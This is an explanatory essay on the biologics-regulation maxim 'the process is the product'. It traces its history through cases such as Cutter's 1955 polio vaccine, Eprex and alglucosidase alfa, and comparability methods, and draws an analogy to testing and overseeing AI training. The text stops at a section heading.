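# "The process is the product": biologics manufacturing control and the oversight of AI training

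## What the doctrine says and where it came from

"The process is the product" is a maxim among companies that make biologics and the agencies that regulate them. A biologic is a medicine made in or from living organisms, such as a vaccine, an antibody or a cell therapy. Regulators rely partly on end-product testing, which means tests on the finished batch (the output of one production cycle, also called a "lot"). They also require process control, which means that the manufacturer must fix, monitor and record the steps and conditions of production so that the output stays within known limits. The maxim is still in official use. The US National Institutes of Health's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Biological Products* (2024), written for people developing new medicines, calls it "critical to remember".

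Large AI models seem to pose a similar problem, because no finite set of tests fully characterizes them either. Whether the reasoning behind biologics control also applies to AI training depends on what that reasoning is, which is unclear from the maxim alone.

### Small molecules and biologics

A chemist who makes a small synthetic drug can check the finished product. An aspirin molecule has 21 atoms in a known arrangement, and standard instruments can confirm the arrangement and test for impurities. Two factories may use different reactions and still produce the same aspirin. *Frequently Asked Questions About Therapeutic Biological Products*, a US Food and Drug Administration page for small companies, describes traditional drugs in general as pure substances that are "easily analyzed after manufacture".

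Antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to bind its targets, are much larger than small-molecule drugs. *The pharmacology and therapeutic applications of monoclonal antibodies* gives the weight of a small-molecule drug as less than 700 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom) and that of an antibody as about 146,000. Their size matters more because the antibody molecules in a vial are not all identical. The cells that produce the protein attach sugars to it and trim its ends, not always in the same way, and chemical reactions alter it further afterwards. The resulting variants depend on the type of cell and the conditions in the tank. The conditions listed in *Consistency of quality attributes for the glycosylated monoclonal antibody Humira® (adalimumab)*, a paper on a widely used arthritis drug, are the growth medium, time, aeration, acidity and temperature.

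*Native CZE-MS analysis of antibodies and hemoglobin* reports a recent measurement of one brand of adalimumab, which separated the molecules by electric charge and then weighed them. The paper numbers fifteen peaks. Some molecules had kept one or two lysines (an amino acid) at the end of the chain, some had lost an aspartic acid (another amino acid), and some carried extra sugars. Two of the variants were lighter than the main form by about 116 and 115 daltons, masses too close together for the mass spectrometer to resolve on a whole antibody. Only the charge separation distinguished them, because one carries two extra positive charges and the other carries one, so they migrate differently.

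Much of this variation is harmless. NIH treats slight differences between lots as "typical and expected". The international guideline that *Macro- and Micro-Heterogeneity of Natural and Recombinant IgG Antibodies* quotes counts a variant as part of the product if it is active and does no harm, and as an impurity if its activity, efficacy or safety does not match the intended product's. But sorting variants this way requires knowing what each one does in a patient. Manufacturers therefore track quality attributes, which are measurable properties that *may* affect safety or efficacy. One is charge, which can influence how tightly an antibody binds, how long it stays in the blood and how well it keeps in storage.

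The contrast is one of degree, and it does not quite follow the legal categories. *An Unofficial Legislative History of the Biologics Price Competition and Innovation Act* (Carver, Elikan and Lietzan, 2010) describes two products that FDA regulated as ordinary drugs, salmon calcitonin and Premarin. Salmon calcitonin is a hormone of 32 amino acids with no attached sugars, and FDA accepted in 2005 that it could be fully characterized. Premarin is a mixture of estrogens from the urine of pregnant mares, and FDA declined to approve generic copies because nobody could fully characterize the original. Both decisions depended on how much a laboratory could establish about the finished substance.

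### From the 1902 Act to a single licence

Federal control over the production of biologics began in response to contamination, before anyone had a theory about complex molecules. In 1901 doctors treated diphtheria with antitoxin from the blood of immunized horses. The St. Louis health department made its antitoxin from the blood of a horse named Jim, which had tetanus. Thirteen children died, according to FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002). The department had backdated the serum and skipped the usual test on guinea pigs. That same autumn, eleven people in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccination. People suspected the vaccine, which producers then scraped from the skin of infected cattle, but the local board of health never found a contaminated sample.

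Congress responded with the Biologics Control Act of 1902, when the federal government did not yet regulate other drugs. A company could sell a biologic across state lines only if the establishment that made it held a federal licence, and the government could inspect the premises. The first regulations, in force from August 1903, provided for annual licences, inspections, a qualified scientist to supervise production, and the suspension or revocation of licences. FDA describes the Act as the government's first control over the processes for producing biologics. The Act contained no explicit safety standard, but Carver and colleagues read the licence as implicitly requiring a manufacturer to maintain a process that would yield a safe product.

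The St. Louis case is a poor illustration of the later slogan "the process is the product", because a relevant test existed and might well have caught the tetanus if the department had run it. The Act gave inspectors a way to deal with dirty stables and careless producers. The argument that tests cannot describe the product well enough is separate.

In 1944 Congress rewrote the law as part of the Public Health Service Act and required both "the establishment and the products" to meet standards of safety, purity and potency. Carver and colleagues point out that other readings were possible, but officials took the phrase to require separate licences for the plant and the product. Companies needed both until 1997.

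The slogan dates from the years when this double licence began to apply to genetically engineered products. BioPharm International's *Protein Therapeutics and the Regulation of Quality* (2007), a trade-journal history, places the "mantra" between 1986 and 1991, when the first monoclonal antibody and several other proteins from cultured mammalian cells reached the market. Testing the end product revealed very little about how such proteins would perform in patients. The strategy was to keep the commercial process the same as the one that had made the clinical trial batches. The trials showed how material from that process affected people, and keeping the process unchanged linked those results to every later batch.

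FDA (1996) gave its own account of the history in guidance for manufacturers. Biologics had been complex mixtures. Sometimes nobody could identify the active component, or it was mixed with other substances that might change its behaviour, and sometimes the source material could transmit infections. Because the active components were hard to characterize and measure, "a biological product was often defined by its manufacturing process". The process included methods, equipment and facilities, and FDA gave this as a reason for the separate establishment licence. FDA used the past tense deliberately, since the same guidance described how a company could change its process and show comparability, meaning that the new product was similar enough to the old for the earlier clinical evidence to apply.

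In 1995 FDA proposed to stop requiring two licences for well-characterized biotechnology drugs, and in 1997 Congress replaced them with a single licence for all biologics. That licence still covers manufacturing, and FDA describes granting it as a finding that the product, the process and the facilities all meet the requirements.

### Two claims in one slogan

"The process is the product" can mean two things, and they have different consequences.

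The definitional claim is that the process is part of what the medicine *is*, so a different process makes a different product. NIH comes close to this claim, but warns only that any change in manufacturing "can result in a fundamental change to the biological molecule". If the claim held strictly, every new pump and every move to another building would create a new medicine with no clinical evidence behind it, and the company would have to begin its trials again. In its 1996 account, FDA said only that such changes "sometimes required" further clinical studies, so something besides the change itself must decide when they do. The claim works better as a convention. An agency that could not write down exactly what was in the vial wrote down how the company had made it. This is useful in law, where a licence has to attach to something, but it does not settle whether two batches will act alike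 in a patient.

The evidential claim is that control of the process is evidence about batches that tests cannot fully describe. FDA gives the reason for it: a manufacturing change could alter the molecule in ways that standard laboratory techniques might miss and that could still "profoundly alter the safety or efficacy profile". Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A clinical trial shows that batches from a certain process were safe and effective.
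2. Their effect depended on many attributes, some of which nobody measured.
3. The cells, the growth medium, the temperatures and the purification steps largely determine those attributes, measured or not.
4. So a new batch from the same process, run within the same limits, probably shares them.

One can put this in terms of probability. Let S be the statement that a new batch will perform like the trial batches, T that it passed its tests, and C that the process stayed within its limits. The evidential claim is then

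P(S | T and C) > P(S | T).

Once the test results are in, knowing how a product was made helps predict its performance only if the tests missed something relevant. The claim that the process defines the product doesn't depend on how good the tests are, because under that definition a new process makes a different product whatever the tests show.

The argument depends heavily on step 3, an empirical premise that can be false. It holds only if the manufacturer knows which conditions matter, controls them, and has repeated the process enough times to show that the same conditions keep giving the same result. If the manufacturer has missed an influential condition, a batch can be bad even when every listed condition was met. Step 1 matters just as much, because process control can extend a finding from the trial batches to later ones but cannot produce the finding. Without a trial, tight process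 control guarantees at most that the medicine's effects are consistent, whatever they are.

Suppose a company moves production to a new plant and every test gives the same result as before. Under the definitional claim, the company now has a new product. Under the evidential claim, it has lost one reason to think the old trial results still apply, and someone has to judge whether the remaining reasons are enough. A manufacturer that never changes its process doesn't face this question, which may be why the industry could use one slogan for both claims for so long.

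### How developers train a large AI model

A large AI model starts as a network with random weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In initial training, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. In post-training, developers typically train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training strongly influences the model's safety properties, which are stable tendencies that affect whether it causes harm, such as refusing dangerous requests.

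A training recipe consists of the data, code, settings and order of steps. Each training run executes the recipe once and produces one set of weights. A random seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

Developers can read and exactly copy every weight in a model, but they generally cannot yet work out from those billions of numbers how it will respond to a new input, so they test it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible inputs of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and real inputs often run to thousands of tokens.

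Testing therefore means sampling. If 10,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no harmful answer, a standard statistical bound puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A model that answers ten million similar prompts a day could stay within that bound and still fail 3,000 times daily. The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test set. It gives no guarantee for a rare language, a very long conversation or a user who is trying to get a harmful answer. Good test results are informative about those cases only to the extent that the model's behaviour generalizes.

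## How process control stands in for testing, and how it has failed

A typical antibody takes several weeks to make, and the manufacturer collects most of the evidence about its quality before there is a vial to test. The example here is a generic antibody grown in Chinese hamster ovary cells, the usual host. The figures are typical and vary between products.

### From cell bank to vial

Each batch starts with one or more frozen vials of cells. Years earlier, the company picked a single cell that made the antibody well, grew it into a large population and froze the cells in vials as a master cell bank. One master vial supplies a working cell bank, which provides the vials for each batch. The licence fixes the cell line and the procedure for making new banks. Technicians test each bank for identity and for viruses and bacteria, and a bank that fails cannot be used. If too few cells survive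 thawing, they throw the culture away and thaw another vial.

Regulators take a change of cells seriously. *Quality changes to approved biotherapeutic product* (Hamel and Kang, 2019) describes training exercises based on World Health Organization guidelines. In these exercises, a new master cell bank grown from the original clone in the same medium counts as a moderate change, and one from a closely related hamster line counts as major. A switch to mouse cells would probably need a new licence application, because they would probably attach different sugars to the product.

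Staff then move the growing culture through a series of larger vessels into the production bioreactor, a tank that may hold 2,000 to 15,000 litres, where it stays for about two weeks. The company fixes the growth medium, the feeding schedule and the permitted ranges for temperature, acidity and dissolved oxygen. Probes measure these three conditions continuously, and staff take regular samples to count live cells and check sugar and waste products. If a valve sticks and the tank spends three hours a degree above its limit, the operator records a process deviation, meaning a departure from the documented procedure. The quality unit, which is independent of production and can reject a batch, then investigates. Its staff check whether earlier experiments covered that temperature, perhaps order extra tests on the antibody's sugars, and decide whether the batch can continue. Staff also send a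 sample of the culture for virus testing before purification, and a positive result normally stops the batch.

To purify the antibodies, the company first removes the cells. The remaining liquid passes through a column of protein A, a bacterial protein that binds antibodies and lets most other material wash through. Acid releases the antibodies from the column, and the company keeps them in acid for perhaps an hour to destroy viruses that have a fatty envelope. Further columns remove hamster proteins, DNA and clumped antibody, and a filter with pores about 20 nanometres wide catches many of the viruses that survive acid. The procedure fixes the buffers, the flow rates, the acidity and length of the hold, and how often staff may reuse a column. Staff measure yield and leftover impurities, and they test the virus filter for leaks after use. If it leaks, they may filter the batch again only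 if the company has validated the repeat. If someone ends the acid hold twenty minutes early, the final vial may look the same, and the batch record may be the only evidence of the mistake.

Filling is risky because the company cannot heat-sterilize the sealed vials without ruining the antibody. The company adds stabilizers, passes the liquid through a sterilizing filter and fills the vials in a room with filtered air. It fixes the formula, the stopper and the maximum filling time. Staff check the fill weights and the filter, and sample the air and the operators' gloves for microbes. If they find bacteria on a glove, the company investigates the vials filled during that session.

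The release tests begin only at this point. In Hamel and Kang's exercises, they include clarity and colour, identity, three measures of purity, bacterial toxins, sterility, and a potency test on living cells. Even if a batch passes all of them, the quality unit can reject it because of something in the batch record. US manufacturing rules also require the company to ask whether an unexplained failure affects other batches.

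A manufacturing failure can therefore count against batches in which nobody found a defect. In 2004, the vaccine maker Chiron found defects in nine of 100 lots of flu vaccine from its British plant. After an inspection, the FDA declared that none of the plant's vaccine for the US market was safe to use, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA Says All of Chiron's Liverpool Flu Vaccine Output Is Unsafe* (2004).

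### What a test of twenty vials can show

Sterility testing destroys the vials, so a company can test only a few of them. Suppose a fraction *p* of the vials in a large batch contain bacteria, scattered at random, and that the test never misses a contaminated vial. The chance that a sample of *n* vials includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of vials are contaminated, a sample of 20 has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including at least one contaminated vial. If 0.1% are contaminated, the chance is about 2%. For a 95% chance of detection, a company would have to test about 300 vials in the first case and about 3,000 in the second, which would use up a large part of many batches.

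Companies get a better estimate by running the filling line with nutrient broth in place of the medicine, then incubating the vials and looking for growth. If none of 5,000 vials turns cloudy, the contamination rate under those conditions is probably below 0.06% (the 95% bound). No patient needs those vials, so the company can test every one. But the result applies to a later batch of medicine only if the staff fill it in the same way.

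The formula covers defects that differ from vial to vial, but an antibody's sugar pattern is much the same in every vial because the manufacturer mixes the liquid before filling. Testing one vial would be enough to reveal a change in the sugars, provided that someone had thought to measure it and knew how it would affect a patient. Testing more vials doesn't help if the tests don't measure the attribute that changed.

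### Validation and consecutive batches

Process validation means showing that a process reliably gives an acceptable product. FDA's 2011 guidance divides it into three stages. The company first learns which variables matter, often in small tanks where it can push temperature or acidity to the edge of the proposed range. It then makes batches at full scale with extra sampling. After approval, it keeps watching the data for drift.

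The second stage by convention consists of three consecutive conforming batches, though FDA's guidance sets no number. Three batches are a very weak statistical sample. A process that fails one time in five would pass 51% of the time (0.8³), and three successes alone rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence. Most of the assurance has to come from other evidence, chiefly the small-scale experiments and the thousands of measurements inside each batch.

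Virus removal shows how much a company can learn from such experiments. Hamster cells produce particles that resemble retroviruses, and a dose might need a litre of culture containing a billion of them. A laboratory estimates how many survive purification by adding a large known quantity of a test virus to a miniature version of each step and measuring the reduction. If the steps together reduce the virus by a factor of 10¹⁵, the expected number left per dose is 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁵, or one particle in a million doses, which is too few for any release test to measure.

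The multiplication assumes that particles that survive one step are no harder to remove at the next. Manufacturers therefore combine steps that work in different ways, such as acid and filtration, and can't simply count the same acid treatment twice. In 1955, a similar extrapolation that relied on a single chemical treatment failed badly.

### Five conditions for trusting an untested batch

The evidential claim behind process control depends on five conditions:

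1. Some batches from the process were tested in patients.
2. The attributes that matter depend on process variables that the manufacturer can control.
3. The manufacturer repeats the process within validated limits.
4. Staff detect and record deviations.
5. Release tests catch gross failures.

The conditions support one another. A weak release test matters less when the process is well understood, and a manufacturer with good deviation records can notice that a variable is missing from the list. Three well-known cases show what happens when one or more conditions fail.

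### Cutter, 1955

Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by growing the virus in monkey kidney cells and then killing it with formaldehyde. On 12 April 1955 the US government licensed six companies to make the vaccine. Two weeks later doctors were reporting polio in children who had received vaccine from one of them, Cutter Laboratories of California, and on 27 April the Surgeon General asked the company to recall all of its vaccine.

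By October the government had linked 204 cases to Cutter's vaccine. *A Summary of Data on Cases of Poliomyelitis* (Nathanson and Hall, 1955) lists 79 among vaccinated people and 125 among their families and neighbours. Across both groups, 158 people were paralysed and 11 died. The risk varied widely between production lots. About 34,000 people received one lot with no reported cases among them, while 35 of the roughly 73,000 people who received another fell ill. Two lots accounted for 51 of the 70 cases among vaccinated people that investigators could trace to a lot.

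**The missing variable.** Manufacturers had expected the process itself to make the vaccine safe, with testing as a check, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). The reason for this confidence was a straight line. When Salk plotted the logarithm of the amount of live virus against time in formaldehyde, it fell steadily for the first two or three days, after which there was too little virus to measure easily. Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1956), reconstruct the reasoning with typical numbers. Let *T* be the number of infectious doses in half a cubic centimetre after *t* days. Then

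log₁₀ *T* = 6 − 2.4*t*.

After two and a half days *T* is 1. If the line continues to day six, one infectious dose remains in every 125 million cubic centimetres. Salk had written that running the reaction for three times the period needed to reach the baseline "guarantees absolute safety".

Now suppose that scraps of tissue shield a tiny fraction of the virus from the formaldehyde. The equation becomes

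*T* = 10^(6 − 2.4*t*) + 10^(−2).

At two and a half days *T* is 1.01 instead of 1, a difference too small for anyone to have measured. By day six the first term is almost zero and the second has not changed, which leaves one infectious dose in every 50 cubic centimetres. Each injection was one cubic centimetre. Cornfield and colleagues offered this as a simplified model and then examined real production data from one unnamed manufacturer. The curves for material that failed its first test after treatment had much the same shape as the curves for material that passed, so the early part of a curve did not show which material would fail.

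This was a failure of condition 2. Cutter controlled formaldehyde, heat and time, but something else also mattered, and it is less certain what that was in Cutter's plant. The Public Health Service concluded that the company had not fully inactivated the virus but could not find the exact reasons, according to TIME's 1955 news report *Cutter Verdict*. The vaccine historian Paul Offit, in *Companies, Courts, and Cutter Case*, blames poor filtration, which left cell debris around the virus. Cornfield and colleagues mention a more worrying possibility, that formaldehyde might harden the protein around a virus particle, so that it stays inactive in a laboratory culture and becomes infectious only when enzymes in the body free it. They knew of no evidence for or against this, but if it were true, the culture test would not detect the virus that had survived the process.

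The manufacturers already had evidence that the straight line was unreliable. Cornfield and colleagues examined data from five successive lots, made up of 104 separately produced components. Twelve of the components had failed their first culture test after the treatment should have been complete. The Public Health Service found that such failures were fairly common across the industry.

It learned this only after the accident. Companies had to submit records only for the lots they wanted to release, so a regulator who saw ten clean lots could not tell whether the company had made ten or had made fifteen and discarded five. In the second case, the five failures would have been evidence about the ten that passed, since a process that often leaves live virus will sometimes leave too little for the test to catch. Condition 4 requires someone to record deviations, and the companies had recorded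 many of them, but the people who licensed the lots didn't have those records.

Condition 1 was also weaker than it looked. The 1954 field trial used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter had made lots that passed the tests, but the organizers used the two largest producers to reduce variation. This was reasonable, but it meant the trial gave no direct evidence about Cutter's production. The trial vaccine also contained a preservative that manufacturers later dropped because it weakened the vaccine. Officials regarded the version without it as technically a different product and asked for more data, which Salk supplied for some 6,000 children.

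The contaminated batches had passed the required safety tests, according to CDC's *Historical Vaccine Safety Concerns*. If a liquid contains *m* virus particles per cubic centimetre and a laboratory tests *v* cubic centimetres, the chance of finding none is e^(−*mv*). With five particles per litre, the liquid would pass a test of 500 cubic centimetres 8% of the time. The government's revised rules required two such tests on each of the three virus strains and a test of another 1,500 cubic centimetres of the final mixture. At the same level of contamination, the chance of passing all these tests is below one in 100,000.

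That figure assumes that the culture always detects a single particle. Cornfield and colleagues cite electron microscope estimates that only one particle in 30 to 60 may be detected. With one in 30, their formula implies that the new tests would pass the contaminated vaccine about two times in three. But a single particle might be equally unlikely to infect a child, so the test mainly needs to be at least as sensitive to the virus as a child is. The evidence on this was limited but encouraging. When laboratories retested 16 of Cutter's 17 filling lots, all six that had caused excess cases tested positive, and so did two that had not.

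The government moved scientists into the plants, required larger samples, and began to look at all of a company's production. A new expert committee approved each lot, weighing the plant's record of consistency as heavily as the lot's own tests. Cornfield and colleagues tried to work out how long a clean record should be. If a laboratory tests 4,500 cubic centimetres of every lot, and no more than five cubic centimetres in 100,000 contain detectable virus, which was the goal, then at least 80% of lots should pass. A run of 20 clean lots would show this with about 99% confidence, because a plant with an 80% pass rate would produce such a run only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰).

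US regulators later required a shorter run of successful lots. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Standards for Viral Vaccines* (1996), a company could release a killed polio vaccine lot only if it belonged to a series of five consecutive lots, all made by the same process and all free of detectable live virus. The strain pools that went into the lot had to meet the same standard. A manufacturer whose lots failed one time in five would still get through a given run of five about a third of the time. But a failed lot now affected whether the lots around it could be released, so a company could no longer just discard it and carry on. The same regulations required filtration before the formaldehyde treatment and, in most cases, again during it.

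The Public Health Service concluded from the Cutter incident that precise products depend mainly on tests during production, and that a final test cannot replace them. But Cornfield and colleagues, who worked for the same service, warned that relying only on a process with a good record "may be hazardous". Both were right about 1955, because the process was unreliable and the tests were too weak to reveal it.

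### Eprex

Eprex is a brand of erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells, and kidney patients take it for anaemia. In 1998 its manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, changed the formulation it sold outside the United States. European regulators worried that human albumin, a blood protein used as a stabilizer, might transmit disease, so the company replaced it with polysorbate 80, a detergent, and glycine.

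Over the next few years doctors saw a rise in pure red cell aplasia. In these patients, antibodies against the drug also attacked their own erythropoietin. Their marrow almost stopped producing red cells, and they needed transfusions. *Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy* (Bennett et al., 2004) counted 175 reported cases with Eprex from January 1998 to April 2004, against 11 and 5 for two competing brands. For 2001 to 2003, it estimated 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years for the new formulation and 6 for the old one.

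Nobody has settled the cause. One theory is that the detergent formed tiny clusters with erythropoietin on their surface, which the immune system mistook for a virus. Scientists at Johnson & Johnson favoured another, that the detergent drew chemicals that provoked the immune reaction out of the rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes. Critics doubted that the chemicals were potent enough. Poor refrigeration may have made the protein clump, and injection under the skin, which had become more common, carries a higher risk than injection into a vein. The company switched to coated stoppers, and regulators told doctors to stop giving the drug to kidney patients under the skin. Cases then fell sharply, but several things had changed at about the same time, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

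Hamel and Kang write that the formulation change caused the rise. BioPharm International says only that the two were associated, which fits the evidence better. The old formulation's rate of 6 was already well above the competitors' rates of about 1 or less, so the new stabilizer may not explain everything.

Eprex bears mainly on conditions 2 and 3. The company had deliberately changed its process, and one of the variables that mattered may have been a rubber stopper that nobody considered part of the medicine. Condition 1 offered little protection, because the real test in patients for a side effect this rare happens after the product is on sale. At 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years, a trial with 1,000 patient-years of treatment would have had about a 16% chance of including even one case, and a 95% chance would have required nearly 17,000 patient-years.

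### Alglucosidase alfa

Patients with Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disease, lack an enzyme that breaks down glycogen, a stored form of sugar. Alglucosidase alfa replaces the enzyme. Genzyme, an American company, won US approval for it in 2006 under the name Myozyme and made it in 160-litre bioreactors. Demand soon exceeded supply, so the company moved production to 2,000-litre bioreactors.

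A larger tank is harder to mix, so the cells in it may be exposed to different levels of oxygen and waste even when the probes give the same readings. Regulators prefer companies to deal with this early. *Regulation of immunotherapeutic products for cancer and FDA's role in product development* (Vatsan, Bross and colleagues, 2013) recommends scaling up before the final large trials, so that patients in those trials receive the product the company intends to sell.

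In this case the laboratory tests did find a difference. The enzyme from the larger tanks carried somewhat different sugars, and muscle cells use some of these sugars to recognize the enzyme and take it in. In 2008 FDA told Genzyme to treat the two versions as different products and to apply for a separate licence. European regulators let the company sell the larger-scale version under the existing name.

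The immediate problem was condition 3, because a 2,000-litre process does not repeat a 160-litre one. Condition 2 was also in doubt, because an attribute that might matter had shifted with the scale. Nobody had shown that the new version was worse, but FDA held that the earlier trials no longer counted as evidence for it, and that the laboratory results could not show whether the difference would affect a patient. FDA therefore wanted condition 1 met again.

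The decision made adults in the United States wait while the application went through review, some of them in a special access programme. In 2010 FDA approved the enzyme made at large scale under a new name, Lumizyme, for patients aged eight and over with the late-onset form of the disease. The main evidence was a placebo-controlled trial of 90 patients, in which those on the drug walked farther and breathed somewhat better. The youngest patients stayed on Myozyme from the small tanks. In 2014 FDA decided that the two products were biochemically comparable after all and opened Lumizyme to all ages.

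## Whether better measurement has made the doctrine obsolete

One company made both versions of the Pompe enzyme that FDA judged comparable in 2014. Companies that develop original biologics have long argued that, because the process is the product, a competitor with its own cells and equipment and no access to their records cannot make the same medicine. A biosimilar is a medicine that regulators approve as highly similar to an existing biologic, although a different company makes it by its own process. The category makes sense only if the originators' argument is wrong, or at least too strong.

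Before Congress created an approval route for these medicines in March 2010, generic companies mostly called them "generic biologics" and originators "follow-on biologics". Carver and colleagues, lawyers who were involved in many of the discussions, admit that advocacy influenced the choice of words.

The originators weaken their position by changing their own processes, usually without repeating their trials afterwards. Their best answer is that a company changing its own process knows much more than a competitor. It has the old cell bank, samples from every intermediate step and the records of all its past batches, while the competitor has only finished vials bought on the market. This advantage is real, but it is one of evidence, and better measurement of the finished vials can reduce it.

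### How a company shows comparability

FDA's 1996 guidance and ICH Q5E set out the method. Regulators and industry from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on Q5E in 2004 through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation. The guideline covers changes that a manufacturer makes to its own process.

The company starts by describing the change and working out what it could affect. A new growth medium might alter the antibody's sugars, for example, and a new purification column might let different impurities through.

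It then chooses tests that could detect those effects. In addition to the routine release tests, FDA expects the more elaborate tests that the company originally used to characterize the molecule, new ones if the change calls for them, and measurements at the production step that changed. At least one test should measure what the medicine does, preferably by the mechanism that matters in patients. A product with several unrelated activities may need several such tests.

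Next, the company tests old and new batches side by side. The results rarely match exactly. FDA warned that a minor alteration can substantially affect how a product acts in the body, and that a major one can have no effect. To be comparable under Q5E, products must be highly similar, and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that the remaining differences will not harm safety or efficacy. The criteria are stricter for impurities than for harmless variants, according to *Macro- and Micro-Heterogeneity of Natural and Recombinant IgG Antibodies*.

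If doubt remains, the company adds studies in animals or people. FDA may want an animal study of blood levels even when all the laboratory results match, because laboratory tests can miss changes in how long a protein stays in the body. It may want a similar study in people for a new formulation. FDA usually expects a new clinical trial if the products differ in a way that could matter to patients. It may also want one when the test results match, if the tests were too weak to reveal such a difference.

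FDA thought that a new storage container might need only release tests and stability data. That looks optimistic after Eprex, where a rubber stopper is still one of the suspected causes of the adverse reactions.

### Which changes need permission

A US company must assess every change before it sells the resulting product, but how it reports the change depends on the risk. The rule is section 601.12 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which FDA revised in 1997 to create three tiers:

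- **Major changes** have a substantial potential to harm the product's safety or effectiveness. The company must wait for FDA's approval before it sells anything made the new way. Examples are a new formulation, a new cell line and a different method of removing viruses.
- **Moderate changes** require a filing at least 30 days before sale, and the company may go ahead if FDA does not object in that time. Replacing a piece of equipment with a similar but not identical one can fall in this tier. FDA lets some moderate changes take effect as soon as it receives the filing.
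- **Minor changes** go in an annual report. An example is a longer shelf life based on a testing plan that FDA has already approved.

A company can also ask FDA to approve a plan in advance that lists the tests it will run and the results it must get. The company may then report the change in a lower tier.

The tiers depend on the kind of change the company makes, before anyone looks at the laboratory results. The US rule puts a new master cell bank in the major tier, whereas the WHO-based exercises that Hamel and Kang describe treat a new bank made from the original clone as moderate. Regulators who accept comparability data therefore still use knowledge of the process to decide how much evidence to ask for and whether to see it before the product is sold.

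### Avonex and the Berlex lawsuit

An early test came within weeks of the 1996 guidance. Biogen had run its main trial of an interferon for multiple sclerosis with material made in Germany by a joint venture. The venture collapsed, and Biogen had to develop a new cell line and make the protein itself. Its first replacement did not match the trial material closely enough, so it made another. The FDA compared the second replacement with the trial material, using laboratory tests and a study of blood levels in people, and found them comparable. In May 1996 it approved the new material as Avonex, although the main trial had used the German material.

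Berlex Laboratories, which sold a competing interferon called Betaseron, sued FDA, arguing among other things that the agency could not license one product based on trials of another. FDA's regulations required data showing that "the manufactured product" was safe and effective. In the guidance, FDA had interpreted this phrase to allow trial data from a precursor if the company showed the two were comparable. A federal court in Washington accepted that interpretation later that year.

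The ruling settled what FDA was allowed to do. The scientific question was harder, especially because both the cell line and the plant had changed. In that respect Avonex was closer to a biosimilar than to an ordinary process change, but Biogen had samples of the trial material and the trial data, which a competitor would not have had. The failure of the first replacement shows that the comparison could give a negative result.

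### An omalizumab biosimilar changes its process

A recent example involves both kinds of comparison. Omalizumab, sold as Xolair, is an asthma drug that binds immunoglobulin E (IgE), the antibody responsible for allergic reactions. China approved a biosimilar called CMAB007 in 2023, and its maker then changed the process to increase the yield, which rose fivefold. The company kept the cell line and the 1,500-litre tank but changed the growth medium, extended the culture from 10–14 days to 12–16, and replaced one purification column with a different type.

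Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Arm, Tiered Comparability Strategy Bridging Post-Approval Process Changes*, compared nine batches from the new process with 28 from the old one and 14 of Xolair. They sorted the attributes by risk:

- For the two measures most likely to affect patients, bioactivity and binding, each new batch had to fall within 1.5 standard deviations of the average for the earlier batches and for Xolair.
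- For medium-risk attributes, such as sugars, the limit was three standard deviations, and impurities had fixed limits.
- For low-risk attributes, or those that are hard to reduce to a number, the team looked for a match with the expected structure or a similar profile.

Some of the resulting limits were:

| Attribute | Limits from the old process | Limits from Xolair |
|---|---|---|
| Bioactivity | 91–113% | 91–121% |
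| Binding activity | 90–106% | 88–114% |
| Affinity for IgE | 97–104% | 94–107% |
| Single, unclumped antibody | at least 97.8% | at least 97.5% |
| Main charge form | at least 78.0% | at least 77.4% |

Wang and colleagues report that the new product met the criteria for every critical attribute. It had slightly more of one sugar structure than Xolair, but no more than the old version. They considered this harmless because omalizumab works by binding IgE with its arms, and the sugars are on its stem. The new product also formed fewer clumps than the old one during storage at 25 °C.

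How much the nine passing batches show depends on how strict the limits were. The estimates here assume that the results follow a normal curve and that the limits come from accurately known averages and standard deviations. Even if nothing had changed, all nine batches would fall within 1.5 standard deviations on a given attribute only about 28% of the time (0.866⁹). If the average had shifted by one standard deviation, they would all pass about 3% of the time. The three-deviation limit is much looser, and nine batches with the same shift would all pass about 81% of the time. The study was therefore good evidence against a moderate change in what the antibody does, but much weaker evidence against a moderate change in its sugars. The limits also depend on how variable the comparison product is. Xolair's bioactivity varied more from batch to batch, so its range is wider.

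One result fits less well. The team separated each product into three fractions by electric charge and tested their bioactivity. The main fraction from the new process measured 93–109%, against 126% for the old process and 117% for Xolair. Wang and colleagues call the variants comparable. Each comparison product has only one value per fraction, so differences between assay runs may explain the gap, and the whole product was within its limits. Still, the new process had lower bioactivity than both comparison products in all three fractions.

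The company then gave 114 healthy men a single dose of either the new product or Xolair and tracked the drug's level in their blood for 106 days. Total exposure to the new product was 99.8% of exposure to Xolair, with a 90% confidence interval of 91.5% to 108.9%, within the required range of 80% to 125%. About one man in ten in each group developed antibodies against the drug. There were no serious adverse events, but with only 57 men on the new product, the trial could rule out only rates above about 5%. The manufacturer ran the trial, which used one batch of each product and included no patients with asthma.

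Wang and colleagues left the old version of CMAB007 out of the trial and used Xolair as the comparator because of what they call "biological drift". If a company makes five changes and each shifts an attribute by one standard deviation in the same direction, every new version will look much like the last, but the fifth will be five standard deviations from the starting point. Comparing each version with the original drug prevents this, unless the original has drifted too. Originals sometimes drift, and Wang and colleagues cite work on drift in Herceptin, a breast cancer antibody.

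### Dropping the efficacy trial

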